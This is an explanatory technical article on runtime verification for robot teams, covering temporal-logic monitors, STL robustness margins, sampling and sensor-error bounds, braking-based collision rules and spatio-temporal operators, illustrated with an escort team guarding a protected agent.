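# Runtime verification of robot teams: collision avoidance and escort shielding

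## What is checked, and when: traces, monitors and an example team

Runtime verification checks a system while it runs. Someone writes a rule in a formal language, and a program observes the system and reports whether its behaviour so far has followed the rule. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, stresses that the method works even without a model of the system. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, trace the research community to a workshop founded in 2001. They consider any system whose behaviour can be observed over time a possible subject, so robots and robot teams qualify.

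A robot team must follow rules that do not apply to a single robot. Its members must not run into each other, and if the team exists to protect someone, they must also stand in the right places. *The Emergence of Complex Bodyguard Behavior Through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies a typical escort problem, in which robot bodyguards protect a VIP in a crowded public space purely by where they position themselves. Each robot has to follow the VIP, react to any bystander who heads towards the VIP, and coordinate with the other robots. *Universal Policies to Learn Them All* (2019) put four simulated bodyguards and ten bystanders around a VIP. In one scenario, unruly bystanders crossed a line to reach the VIP, and the bodyguards learned to place themselves in between, "shielding from potential threat".

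"Shield" also has a second meaning. A software shield is a program that blocks or replaces a robot's action when the action would lead to a violation. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) reviews related runtime-assurance designs, in which a robot switches to a verified safety controller once a monitor flags danger. Escort shielding depends on where the robots are physically positioned, so a robot with a software shield that keeps it from ever hitting a wall may still leave its VIP completely exposed.

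### Traces, monitors and verdicts

Runtime verification checks a trace, the time-stamped record of the states of all agents in one run. An agent here is anything that moves and makes choices: the escorts, the protected agent they guard, and the threat they guard it from. An agent's state may be only its position, or it may include speed, heading and battery charge. The choice of what to include determines which rules anyone can check afterwards. For example, nobody can tell from a log of positions whether an escort had its camera switched on.

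Herd, Miles and colleagues (2015) point out in *Monitoring Hierarchical Agent-based Simulation Traces* that the trace of a team holds many histories at once, one for each agent, one for each group of agents, and one for the whole population. An escort's top speed is part of its own history, while the distance between two escorts is part of the pair's. Whether *some* escort stands between the threat and the protected agent depends on all the escorts together. Rules about collisions and cover are therefore rules about groups, and cannot be checked one robot at a time.

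A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether a rule holds. A tool usually generates the monitor from a rule written in a formal language, most often some form of temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events. Engineers then connect the monitor to the system so that it receives the right measurements. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, distinguish online monitoring, which happens during the run, from offline monitoring, which happens afterwards on a recording. An online monitor takes in one new state at a time, has limited time and memory for each, and should disturb the running system as little as possible. Offline, speed matters less and the monitor can go back over the data. In their basic form, both kinds only detect violations, and responding to them is a separate job.

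A monitor outputs one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated or undecided. Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor with only the first two misleads. Suppose the rule is that no two robots ever touch. After ten seconds without contact, "violated" is wrong, but so is "satisfied", since the robots may still touch later. Leucker and Schallhart say a good monitor should give a definite verdict only if no continuation of the run could overturn it, and should give it as soon as that condition holds. Bollig proves that the first requirement makes a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" permanent, so a run with a collision remains in violation whatever the robots do afterwards.

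A simulated run has no unknown future once it ends, so Herd and colleagues allow "undecided" only in the middle of a simulation trace, never at its end. A monitor can also miss a violation because the message that would have revealed it was lost. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a monitor must sometimes return "unknown" if it has to give a verdict by a deadline and must not be wrong. For now, we assume that the monitor receives all the data.

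### Safety and liveness

Rules differ in what a finite trace can reveal about them. The standard division into safety and liveness properties comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who described both in 1977. Safety already had a formal definition when *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) provided one for liveness. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually does.

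Alpern and Schneider define a rule as the set R of infinite traces that it permits, treating a run that stops as if its last state repeated forever. R is a safety property if every trace outside R has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace in R, so every violation is visible in some finite part of the trace. R is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that gives a trace in R.

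"No two members of the team ever touch" is a safety property. A monitor can report a violation as soon as it occurs, but it can never report "satisfied" while the run may still continue. For the rule "the protected agent eventually reaches the exit", a monitor can confirm success on arrival but can never report a violation, because the agent might still arrive later. If a rule requires an escort to keep returning to its charging dock forever, no finite trace can show that the rule has been satisfied or violated. Bollig classes rules of this form as not monitorable, and a monitor for one would output "undecided" for as long as it ran.

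Many rules combine a prohibition with a demand. "The escorts keep formation until the protected agent reaches the exit" forbids the escorts from breaking formation before the agent arrives, and also requires the agent to arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Runtime verification can check whether robots reach a goal if the goal has a deadline. Lamport observes in *Liveness* that "it terminates eventually" is a liveness property, while "it terminates in less than a billion years" is a safety property, since a violation can be observed once the time has passed. Likewise, a monitor for "the protected agent reaches the exit within sixty seconds" will have a definite verdict after a minute at the latest. "Safety" is a technical term here, so a rule against lateness is a safety property even when being late endangers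 nobody.

### Next to model checking and testing

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an escort team will ever collide. The robots' behavior depends on their policy, the function that maps what a robot observes to what it does. In current robotics the policy is often a trained neural network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes such networks as hard to interpret and prone to fail in conditions unlike those of their training. The engineer can't tell whether the team will collide by reading the network, but there are broadly three other ways to approach the question.

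Model checking gives the strongest answer. An engineer builds a finite-state model of the robots and their surroundings, and a program explores every possible execution of the model. If any execution breaks the rule, the program produces one as a counterexample. Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, did this for several mobile robots that share a floor. They checked whether the robots reach their goals, avoid blocking each other forever and avoid collisions, and found rare safety problems that ordinary simulation can miss. Repeated simulations under similar conditions confirmed the model checker's predictions.

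A proof about a model applies to the robots only as far as the model is accurate. Real robots move continuously, but a model checker needs whole numbers and bounded ranges, so Trinh and colleagues had to divide the map, the movements and the laser scans into discrete steps. They used a constant for the free space a robot needs ahead of it, although this depends on speed and braking distance. They also had to adjust the coarseness of the model until it behaved like the robots' actual code in selected scenarios. Finer steps make the model more faithful but add states, and the number of states explodes as robots are added, because each can be doing something different at any moment. The difficulty is worse for learned policies. Manganaris and colleagues judge the assumption that a discrete model can faithfully represent the environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases".

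Testing does not need a model. The engineer picks some situations, runs the team in them and judges whether it behaved as expected. This takes little effort and exercises the real code, but it covers only the situations that someone thought of, and the judgement is often informal. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) concluded that testing and simulation alone are not enough to show that autonomous robots are correct. Falsification is a more thorough form of testing that searches automatically for a run that breaks the rule. It finds bugs well, but Manganaris and colleagues note that failing to find such a run does not guarantee that the team will always follow the rule.

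Runtime verification is close to testing. Leucker and Schallhart call it a form of "passive testing". Like a tester, a monitor checks only the runs that actually take place, but it does not choose them. As in model checking, the verdict follows from a formally stated rule, so two monitors for the same rule must give the same verdict on the same complete trace unless one of them has a bug. Deciding whether one given trace obeys a rule is generally much easier than deciding whether every trace of a model does. The monitor works the same way whether the robots run on a neural network or hand-written code.

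Runtime verification checks only the runs it observes, so a run without a violation establishes nothing about the next one. A monitor that stays in the robots after they go into service checks every run that matters, which is why Leucker and Schallhart also speak of "testing forever". But it checks each run only as it happens, so it detects a collision too late to prevent it.

In practice the three methods support each other. An engineer can attach monitors to a set of tests to get exact verdicts instead of impressions. Monitors can also check whether the assumptions behind a proof hold during operation. Suppose a model checker has shown that the escorts always keep up with the protected agent, provided the threat never moves faster than 2 m/s. If a faster threat appears, the proof no longer applies, and a monitor that tracks the threat's speed would detect this.

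### An example team

The example has a protected agent P, two escorts E1 and E2, and a threat H, all moving on flat ground. The trace below gives their (x, y) positions in metres once a second. Each agent counts as a point.

| Time (s) | P | E1 | E2 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (9, 2) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (8, 3) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | (6, 4) |
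| 3 | (3, 0) | (4.5, 1) | (3.5, 1.5) | (6, 4) |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (6, 0) | (4.9, 1.2) | (7, 4) |

P walks in a straight line at one metre a second. For the first three rows the escorts keep pace, one ahead of P and one to the side, while H comes closer, and then the escorts change formation.

The team members, P, E1 and E2, must always stay at least 1 m apart. Whenever H is within 6 m of P, at least one escort must also be within 0.75 m of the straight line between H and P. Both rules are safety properties because a single row can violate them, and nothing the team does later can undo the violation.

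It is hard to tell at a glance from the table whether the team kept these rules. Checking the first rule takes fifteen distances, one for each pair of team members in each row, and at 3 s the escorts are so close together that it is hard to see whether they are still a full metre apart. The second rule is harder to check. To find the rows where it applies, one must calculate H's distance from P, which neither coordinate gives alone because H approaches at a slant. In those rows, one must then calculate each escort's distance from a line that is also slanted and that shifts whenever P or H moves. The table covers four agents in five rows, but ten minutes of the same team at the same sampling rate would fill about six hundred rows.

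## Writing collision avoidance as a formula

The example team's first rule is that P, E1 and E2 always stay at least 1 m apart. A monitor needs this rule written in a language with exact definitions, and engineers mostly use linear temporal logic (LTL) or signal temporal logic (STL). LTL describes the order of events that are either true or false. STL describes measurements, and it can set time limits and calculate how close a run came to breaking the rule. STL suits distances better, but it takes its operators from LTL.

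### From events to measurements

An LTL formula is built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false in a given state, such as "P is at the exit". The words "and", "or", "not" and "implies" combine them, and temporal operators specify when they are true. If φ and ψ are formulas, "always φ" means φ is true now and at every later moment, and "eventually φ" means φ is true now or at some later moment. "φ until ψ" means ψ becomes true at some point and φ stays true up to then. LTL also has a "next" operator, which refers to the following step. *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Srinivasan and Coogan, 2019) omits this operator because a robot that moves continuously has no following step. The paper gives collision avoidance as its example of an "always" requirement.

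In LTL, the team rule would be "always not too close", with "too close" as a proposition. The formula does not define "too close", so separate code has to decide from the positions whether two robots are too close. The monitor receives the same input for a pair 1.01 m apart as for a pair 10 m apart. LTL's operators also cannot express a deadline in seconds.

STL, which Manganaris and colleagues trace to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic, uses numerical measurements directly. Its basic statements are predicates of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state of all agents and h maps that state to a real number. For example, h can be d(i, j) − 1, where d(i, j) is the distance in metres between robots i and j. Each temporal operator has a time interval, so "eventually over [a, b]" means at some moment between a and b seconds from now.

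A formula's time intervals determine how much trace a monitor needs to evaluate it. *Fly-by-Logic* (Pant, Abbas and colleagues, 2018), which plans flights for drone fleets from STL rules, gives the example of a rule that must hold at every moment of the next 2 seconds. Checking the rule at each moment involves the trace from 2 to 4 seconds later, so a monitor can evaluate the whole rule with 6 seconds of trace.

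### The margin

STL gives each formula both a yes-or-no verdict and a signed margin, called robustness, which is positive when the trace keeps the rule and negative when the trace breaks it. The table follows the definitions of the verdict and the margin in *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026).

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Margin at time t |
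|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h is at least 0 at t | the value of h at t |
| not φ | φ does not hold at t | the margin of φ with its sign changed |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds at t | the larger of the two margins |
| always φ, over [a, b] | φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b | the smallest margin of φ in that time |
| eventually φ, over [a, b] | φ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b | the largest margin of φ in that time |
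| φ until ψ, over [a, b] | ψ holds at some moment s from t + a to t + b, and φ holds from t to s | for each s, the smaller of ψ's margin at s and φ's smallest margin from t to s; then the largest of these results |

The definition is recursive, so a program computes the margins of the predicates first, then those of the formulas built from them, and so on. "And" takes the minimum because the formula is only as secure as its weakest part. "Always" also takes the minimum, since it is in effect an "and" over time. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough. "φ implies ψ" is short for "not φ, or ψ", so its margin is the larger of ψ's margin and the negative of φ's margin.

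A margin of exactly zero is inconclusive, as Pant and colleagues note. Two robots exactly 1 m apart satisfy d − 1 ≥ 0 with margin 0, but the negation of that predicate is false and also has margin 0.

### The rule for the team

In STL, the team rule is that d(i, j) − 1 ≥ 0 always holds for every pair of members i and j. "For every pair" is short for writing the condition once per pair and joining the copies with "and". A team of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the example has 3, a team of four has 6 and a team of sixteen has 120. H is not a member, so the rule does not limit how close it can come. Pant and colleagues use a rule of the same form for up to sixteen simulated drones. *Co-design of Control and Planning for Multi-rotor UAVs* (2020) uses one for four drones that must stay at least 0.2 m apart for 20 seconds while they patrol and deliver packages.

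For the example trace, the distances in metres are:

| Time (s) | P to E1 | P to E2 | E1 to E2 | Smallest distance minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.58 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 0.50 |

"Always" takes the smallest entry in the last column, so the rule holds on these five rows with a margin of 0.12 m (0.118 before rounding). That margin comes from E1 and E2 at 3 s, when they change formation.

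The other operators use the same numbers. For the rule "within 4 seconds, P passes the 3.5 m mark on its path", P's x-coordinate minus 3.5 rises from −3.5 to 0.5, and "eventually" takes the largest value, 0.5 m. The rule "the team stays 1 m apart until P passes the mark" has a margin of 0.12 m, because P is past the mark only in the last row, and the smallest separation margin by then is 0.12 m.

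If the other members move as before, adding a member can lower the team's margin but never raise it, because the minimum is taken over more pairs. In simulations by Pant and colleagues, the average margin fell from 0.247 for one drone to 0.137 for five and 0.028 for sixteen. The extra pairs account for only part of this drop. The rule also required all the drones to reach one goal region within the same few seconds, and crowding there kept them from getting far inside it.

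A formula also fixes the meaning of "apart", and that meaning can easily differ from the English description. *Learning-'N-Flying* (2021), on collision avoidance between drones, states its rule in words as a separation of at least δ metres along every axis of motion. But its formula compares δ with the largest coordinate difference, so separation along a single axis is enough. At 3 s, E1 and E2 are 1 m apart in x and 0.5 m apart in y. With δ = 1, their margin is exactly 0 by the formula, −0.5 m by the wording and 0.12 m by straight-line distance. The formula is surely what was intended, since the wording would forbid two drones from ever flying at the same height.

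### Between the samples

The margin of 0.12 m covers only the five sampled instants. Uzun and Açıkmeşe point out that checking sparse samples leaves the motion between them unchecked. The result for an "always" rule can be too optimistic, because a violation can begin and end between two samples, and the result for an "eventually" rule can be too pessimistic, because a robot can reach its goal and leave again between samples.

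A result about samples carries over to continuous time only under conditions on the signal and the sampling, as *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) notes. One such condition is a speed limit. If each escort can drive at up to 2 m/s, two escorts can approach each other at up to 4 m/s. When samples are τ seconds apart, every moment lies within τ/2 of a sample, so the gap between the escorts can fall at most 4 × τ/2 = 2τ metres below the sampled values. The worst case occurs when they drive towards each other at full speed for half the period and apart for the other half. Liu (2019), in *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, proves the general version for LTL rules without "next". Tightening every proposition by at least half the maximum speed times the sampling period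 ensures that a rule that holds at the samples also holds between them. The maximum speed must include the effect of any disturbance to the motion.

At one sample a second, the distance could dip by up to 2 m between samples, far more than the 0.118 m margin. The speed limit allows a violation just after 3 s. E1 and E2 could drive at each other for 0.04 s, which would leave them 0.96 m apart, and still reach their recorded positions at 4 s without exceeding 2 m/s. For a sampled margin of 0.118 m to guarantee the 1 m rule, 2τ must be at most 0.118, so τ must be at most 0.059 s, which requires about 17 samples a second.

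Such rates are common. Pant and colleagues check their planned flights 20 times a second against a stricter version of the rule that accounts for the drones' speed. *The Robotarium* (2016), about a remote-access swarm-robotics testbed, reports collision avoidance for all pairs of robots at more than 30 updates a second.

The speed bound is safe but often stricter than necessary. If the escorts had moved in straight lines at constant speed between rows, the smallest gap in the whole run would be the 1.118 m recorded at 3 s. Yuan and Liu (2025), in *Continuous-Time Control Synthesis for Multiple Quadrotors under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, call guarantees that extend sampled results with such a bound "conditional and conservative". A planner can use a less conservative check because it computes the motion itself. Uzun and Açıkmeşe evaluate the rule at the many intermediate points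 their program already computes when simulating the vehicle, but a monitor that receives only logged positions lacks these points.

### Position error

Errors in the recorded positions also use up some of the margin. If each robot's position may be off by up to e metres, the distance between two robots may be off by up to 2e. The team certainly kept the rule if 2e + 2τ is no more than the sampled margin. With errors of up to 2 cm, the example needs about 26 samples a second instead of 17. With 5 cm it needs about 111, and with 6 cm no sampling rate is enough.

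*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) proves a general form of this, in which the margin changes by at most a constant times the largest error in the signal. The constant depends on the formula and on how steeply its predicates respond to the state. Pant and colleagues state that a trajectory can absorb any disturbance smaller than its margin, but this allows too much disturbance for pairs of robots. If two robots each drift 10 cm towards the other, the gap shrinks by 20 cm, twice the drift of either robot.

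The same arithmetic covers robots that stray from their planned routes. Yuan and Liu require each planned route's margin to exceed the bound on the drone's tracking error plus a constant for things like the drone's physical size. In *Co-design of Control and Planning for Multi-rotor UAVs*, the four-drone plan had a margin of 1.85, and the margin required by the tracking bounds was 1.75.

Industry calculates separation distances with a similar sum. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The required distance is the sum of how far the person and the robot move before the robot reacts, the robot's stopping distance, an allowance for a person reaching into the sensor's field, and the position uncertainty of both. If the person's speed isn't measured,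 the formula uses 1.6 m/s at distances beyond half a metre and 2 m/s at closer range. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives the robot's position uncertainty as typically 0.1 mm, which is small enough to ignore, leaving only the person's.

### Distance, braking distance and time to collision

The stopping distance in that sum has no counterpart in the team rule. When the plain rule turns negative, two fast robots may already be unable to stop in time. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, use a condition that includes braking:

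d − v² / (2(α₁ + α₂)) ≥ D

Here d is the distance between two robots, v is the speed at which they approach each other along the line between them, α₁ and α₂ are their maximum decelerations, and D is the distance they must keep. The fraction is how much the gap shrinks while both robots brake fully. The condition places no constraint on robots that are moving apart. Subtracting D from the left side gives an STL predicate whose margin is still in metres.

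Time to collision is the usual alternative. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the time until two vehicles touch under a prediction of their motion, often that both keep their present velocity. The paper mentions that an STL rule can use such a measure as its signal. For the escort team, the useful version is the time until the pair is only 1 m apart.

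Suppose each escort can brake at 2 m/s². The table gives the distance at which each rule first reports danger as two escorts drive straight at each other.

| Rule reports danger when | Closing at 0.5 m/s | Closing at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| distance is below 1 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| distance is below 3 m | 3.00 m | 3.00 m |
| braking would end below 1 m | 1.03 m | 3.00 m |
| the pair is under 2 s from 1 m | 2.00 m | 9.00 m |

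At 4 m/s the escorts need 2 m to stop, so the plain 1 m rule reports danger 2 m too late. Widening it to 3 m fixes that but causes constant false alarms. It would flag every row of the example trace, including the first three, in which the team moves in step and no robot approaches another. The two-second rule gives the earliest warning for the fast pair, but it reports danger for the slow pair at 2 m, although those escorts could stop within 3 cm. A shorter time limit reduces such alarms but makes the warning too late at high speed. With a limit of a quarter of a second, the warning for the fast pair would come at 2 m, one metre after the last point at which braking works. No single time limit fits every speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance covered in a fixed time grows only in proportion to it.

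The braking rule adjusts to speed, so it is the best default for robots whose braking limits are known. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes a practical advantage of distance-based measures, which is that they come with their own threshold, whereas someone has to choose the threshold for a time-based measure. But Wang and colleagues' condition assumes that both robots brake immediately. With a reaction time of 0.2 s, the fast pair would cover another 0.8 m, so the warning would have to come at 3.8 m.

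Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for automated cars, accounts for this delay. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the required gap behind another car depends on both cars' speeds, the response time, the maximum acceleration, and separate rates for comfortable and emergency braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rules are useful for checking because they turn a question about future safety into a condition that one can verify now. The guarantee holds only if the following car brakes when the condition is about to fail.

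Another weakness of time to collision is that it can be infinite even when two robots are about to pass close together, as in the example at 3 s. If E1 and E2 kept moving at their average velocities from the previous second, they would pass only 0.55 m apart about half a second later. Treated as points, they would not touch, so their time to collision is infinite. Westhofen and colleagues find the measure reliable when one car follows another and much weaker at intersections, where predicted paths cross but the vehicles rarely occupy the same point at the same time. They also describe the predicted distance at closest approach, which avoids this problem.

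The braking rule does raise an alarm at 3 s. With the same velocities, the escorts are closing at 1.57 m/s and need 0.31 m to stop, so the margin is −0.19 m. One second later they are 1.63 m apart. With only one sample a second, we can't tell whether they had already slowed down by 3 s and the alarm was false, or whether the gap did fall below 1 m between samples.

More cautious predictions reduce missed dangers but add false alarms. Ordinary time to collision can understate the risk when vehicles accelerate or brake. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) supplements it with the earliest time at which the two vehicles' reachable regions overlap. One of the paper's measures based on that time stayed high even after both vehicles had stopped.

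### Weaknesses of the margin

Because "always" takes a minimum, the margin of the team rule depends on one pair at one moment. The example run has a margin of 0.12 m. A run in which E1 and E2 stayed 1.12 m apart in all five rows would have the same margin, although it would be far riskier.

Taking the minimum over many runs has the same effect. Sanano, An and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-SMART*, trained a program to drive in a racing game and checked 100 runs against the rule that a car that leaves the track must return within 60 time steps. After they changed the training rewards, the share of runs that kept the rule rose from 8% to 99%. The sum of the margins rose from −1740 to 80, but the lowest margin was −19 both before and after, so someone looking only at the minimum would have seen no improvement. The figures after retraining fit 99 runs with a margin of 1 and a single run at −19.

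Because the margin is a minimum, it is also a poor guide for programs that try to improve it step by step. Uzun and Açıkmeşe name two problems, locality and masking. Locality means that the margin depends only on the single critical moment, so moving P slightly at 1 s in the example does not change it. Masking means that the satisfied parts of a rule can hide the information needed to repair the violated parts.

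Most remedies replace the minimum with an average. A plain average can give a broken rule a positive score. If the margin at 3 s were −0.5 m, for example, the five rows would still average 0.6 m. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) therefore combines two kinds of mean so that the sign stays correct, and *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) adapts the idea to a related logic. Uzun and Açıkmeşe's version, with its smoothing constant close to zero, takes the geometric mean when all the margins are positive. If any are negative, it counts only those. It gives 0.57 for the five rows of the example run, 0.12 for the run that stayed at 1.12 m throughout, and −0.22 for the example run with the margin at 3 s changed to −0.5 m.

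However, an averaged score loses the margin's most useful property, because a score of 0.57 does not mean that the robots can drift by anything like 0.57 m. It therefore cannot replace the minimum in the calculations for sampling and position error. Reporting both numbers makes more sense. Another option is to report the minimum along with how long the run spent in danger. For time to collision, Westhofen and colleagues describe this as the total time below a chosen limit, and they note that the approach works for any measure with a threshold.

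The margin's other weakness is that its size means little when a rule combines quantities with different units. Suppose the escorts must stay 1 m apart and also drive no faster than 2 m/s. Between 3 s and 4 s, E1 averages 1.80 m/s, which leaves a speed margin of 0.20 m/s. The separation margin is 0.12 m, so the minimum of the two numbers is 0.12 and separation seems to be the tighter requirement. If the log recorded distances in centimetres, the numbers would be 12 and 0.20, and speed would seem tighter. The sign of the combined margin is correct in both cases.

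The usual solution is to normalise each margin by dividing it by a typical size for its quantity. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) offers a normalised score of this kind. Someone still has to choose the scale, and that choice can change which margin is tighter. Dividing by the limits, 1 m and 2 m/s, gives 0.12 for separation and 0.10 for speed, so speed is tighter. Dividing the separation margin by a sensor range of 5 m instead gives 0.02, so separation is tighter again. The fuller version of Uzun and Açıkmeşe's method allows weights, which make such priorities explicit, but choosing the weights still requires judgement.

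A margin measured in time avoids mixing units. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) measures how far each robot's trajectory could shift earlier or later before the rule failed. In its example, one drone must be in zone A from time 29 to 31, another must reach zone B by time 20, and at least one of them must be in zone C from 11 to 30. The best plan has a margin of 3 time units, so either drone can run up to 3 units early or late. The braking rule also avoids mixing separation and speed, because it converts closing speed into metres before any minimum is taken.

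## Operators for who is near, linked to or surrounded by whom

The separation rule applies to the same pairs of robots throughout a trace, but in many other team rules the relevant robots change as the team moves. For example, a rule might require every robot to always have a chain of at most three radio links to a robot with a satellite connection, with enough battery in every relay. STL has no operator for "some chain of neighbours", so the formula has to list every possible chain and check that each of its links exists at that moment. In a team of sixteen, each robot has 2,955 possible chains (15 with one link, 210 with two and 2,730 with three). Adding a seventeenth robot means rewriting the formula.

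An engineer can avoid the list, because the function h in an STL predicate may be any function of the team's state. The code that computes h could search for a chain, and the formula could test the result. But the meaning of the rule would then depend on that code, as it did with "too close" in LTL. Spatio-temporal logics instead provide exactly defined operators that search among neighbours.

### The team as a graph

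*A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nenzi, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) presents spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), which keeps the operators of STL and adds spatial ones. The agents are the nodes of a graph, and a weighted edge joins each pair of linked agents. The graph can change from one moment to the next.

The engineer decides what counts as a link and what the weights measure. Nenzi and colleagues describe two graphs for the same set of mobile sensors. One joins sensors within radio range, and the other joins sensors whose regions touch, where a sensor's region is all the points closer to it than to any other sensor. The length of a route is the sum of its edge weights, so it counts hops if every edge has weight 1 and gives the distance travelled if the weights are in metres. Weights can also measure quantities such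 as delay. In the drone simulation in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the weight is the time a message takes, set at 0.2 seconds per metre between the drones.

Suppose agents in the example team have a radio link whenever they are within 2.5 m of each other. In the first three rows, P is linked to both escorts, but the escorts are 2.83 m apart and not linked to each other. The shortest route between them along the links goes through P and is 4 m long. A rule that the escorts stay within 3 m of each other therefore holds in those rows by straight-line distance but fails by graph distance. From 3 s on, all three are linked to one another. H never comes within 2.5 m of anyone, so it has no links.

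A STREL formula is true or false for one agent at one moment. Its predicates refer only to that agent's own state, such as its role, height or battery charge. Only the edges represent relations between agents.

### Reach and escape

The reach operator, φ₁ R[d₁, d₂] φ₂, holds for an agent if a route with a length between d₁ and d₂ leads from it to an agent that satisfies φ₂, and every earlier agent on the route satisfies φ₁. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues compare reach to "until", with steps along a route instead of moments in time. If length is measured in hops, the satellite rule becomes "always (enough battery R[0, 3] has satellite connection)" for a team of any size.

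An agent satisfies the escape formula E[d₁, d₂] φ if a route leads from it to an agent whose distance from it is between d₁ and d₂, and every agent on the route, including both ends, satisfies φ. Nenzi and colleagues illustrate this with a wireless network in which some nodes, called end devices, cannot relay data. If distance is measured in hops, a node satisfies E[2, ∞] (not an end device) when it can send data to a node at least two hops away along a route that contains no end devices.

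Reach measures the length of the route taken, while escape measures the shortest distance between its two ends. At 3 s, the route from P through E2 to E1 is 1.58 + 1.12 = 2.70 m long, but the direct link between P and E1 is 1.80 m. With limits of 2.5 and 3 m, reach accepts E1 as a destination and escape does not. A route may also double back. The route from P to E1 and back is 3.61 m long, so with limits of 3 and 4 m, reach accepts P itself as the destination. A lower limit in a reach formula therefore does not guarantee that the destination is far away, and escape is the right operator when it must be.

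### Somewhere, everywhere and surround

Three further operators are abbreviations built from reach and escape.

| Operator | Definition | Holds for an agent if |
|---|---|---|
| somewhere[d₁, d₂] φ | true R[d₁, d₂] φ | a route with a length between d₁ and d₂ leads to an agent that satisfies φ |
| everywhere[d₁, d₂] φ | not somewhere[d₁, d₂] (not φ) | every agent at the end of such a route satisfies φ |
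| φ₁ surround[d] φ₂ | φ₁ and not (φ₁ R[0, d] not (φ₁ or φ₂)) and not E[d, ∞] φ₁ | it lies in a group of φ₁ agents that ends before distance d, with only φ₂ agents at its border |

The definition of surround has three parts. The agent must satisfy φ₁. No route of length up to d through φ₁ agents may lead to an agent that satisfies neither φ₁ nor φ₂. No route through φ₁ agents alone may lead to an agent at distance d or more.

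In the example, let φ₁ be "is P", φ₂ be "is an escort" and d be 3 m. P satisfies φ₁, its only links lead to escorts, and no other agent satisfies φ₁, so surround holds at P in all five rows, even though both escorts are on the same side of P at 3 s. The graph contains links and lengths but no directions, so surround alone cannot show whether P is protected. The formula would hold even if both escorts drove out of radio range, because P would then have no links and no route could break the rule. To require that an escort be present, an engineer has to add a condition such as "somewhere[0, 3] is an escort".

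Margins work much as they do in STL. For reach and escape, a program finds the smallest margin along each permitted route, then takes the largest of these.

### One formula, two robots

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues give an example with four robots at three moments, 0, 1 and 2. The robots start at (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3). Two robots have a link when they are at most 2 apart, and every link counts as 1. The formula is

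always[0, 2] somewhere[0, 2] (y − 1.5 ≥ 0)

In words, at every moment there must be a robot within two links whose y-coordinate is at least 1.5.

At moment 0, robots 2, 3 and 4 are all linked to one another. Robot 4 has the highest y-coordinate, 3, so robots 2 and 3 both score 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 at that moment. Robot 2 satisfies the formula at all three moments regardless of its links, because its own y-coordinate never falls below 1.5 and an agent counts as being at distance 0 from itself. Robot 2's margin over the whole run is 0.5.

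Robot 3 fails at moment 1. It is linked to robot 1, but no robot within two links is high enough. The highest y-coordinate among them is 0, so robot 3 scores −1.5, which is also its margin over the whole run. The trace and the formula are the same for both robots, so a STREL verdict means little unless we know which agent it applies to.

The order of the operators matters too. Robot 3 satisfies "somewhere[0, 2] always[0, 2] (y − 1.5 ≥ 0)" because at moment 0 it has a link to robot 2, which stays high enough throughout. The spatial operator uses the graph at moment 0, and the temporal operator then checks robot 2 over time, even if the link disappears. A rule about continuous contact therefore needs "always" as the outer operator.

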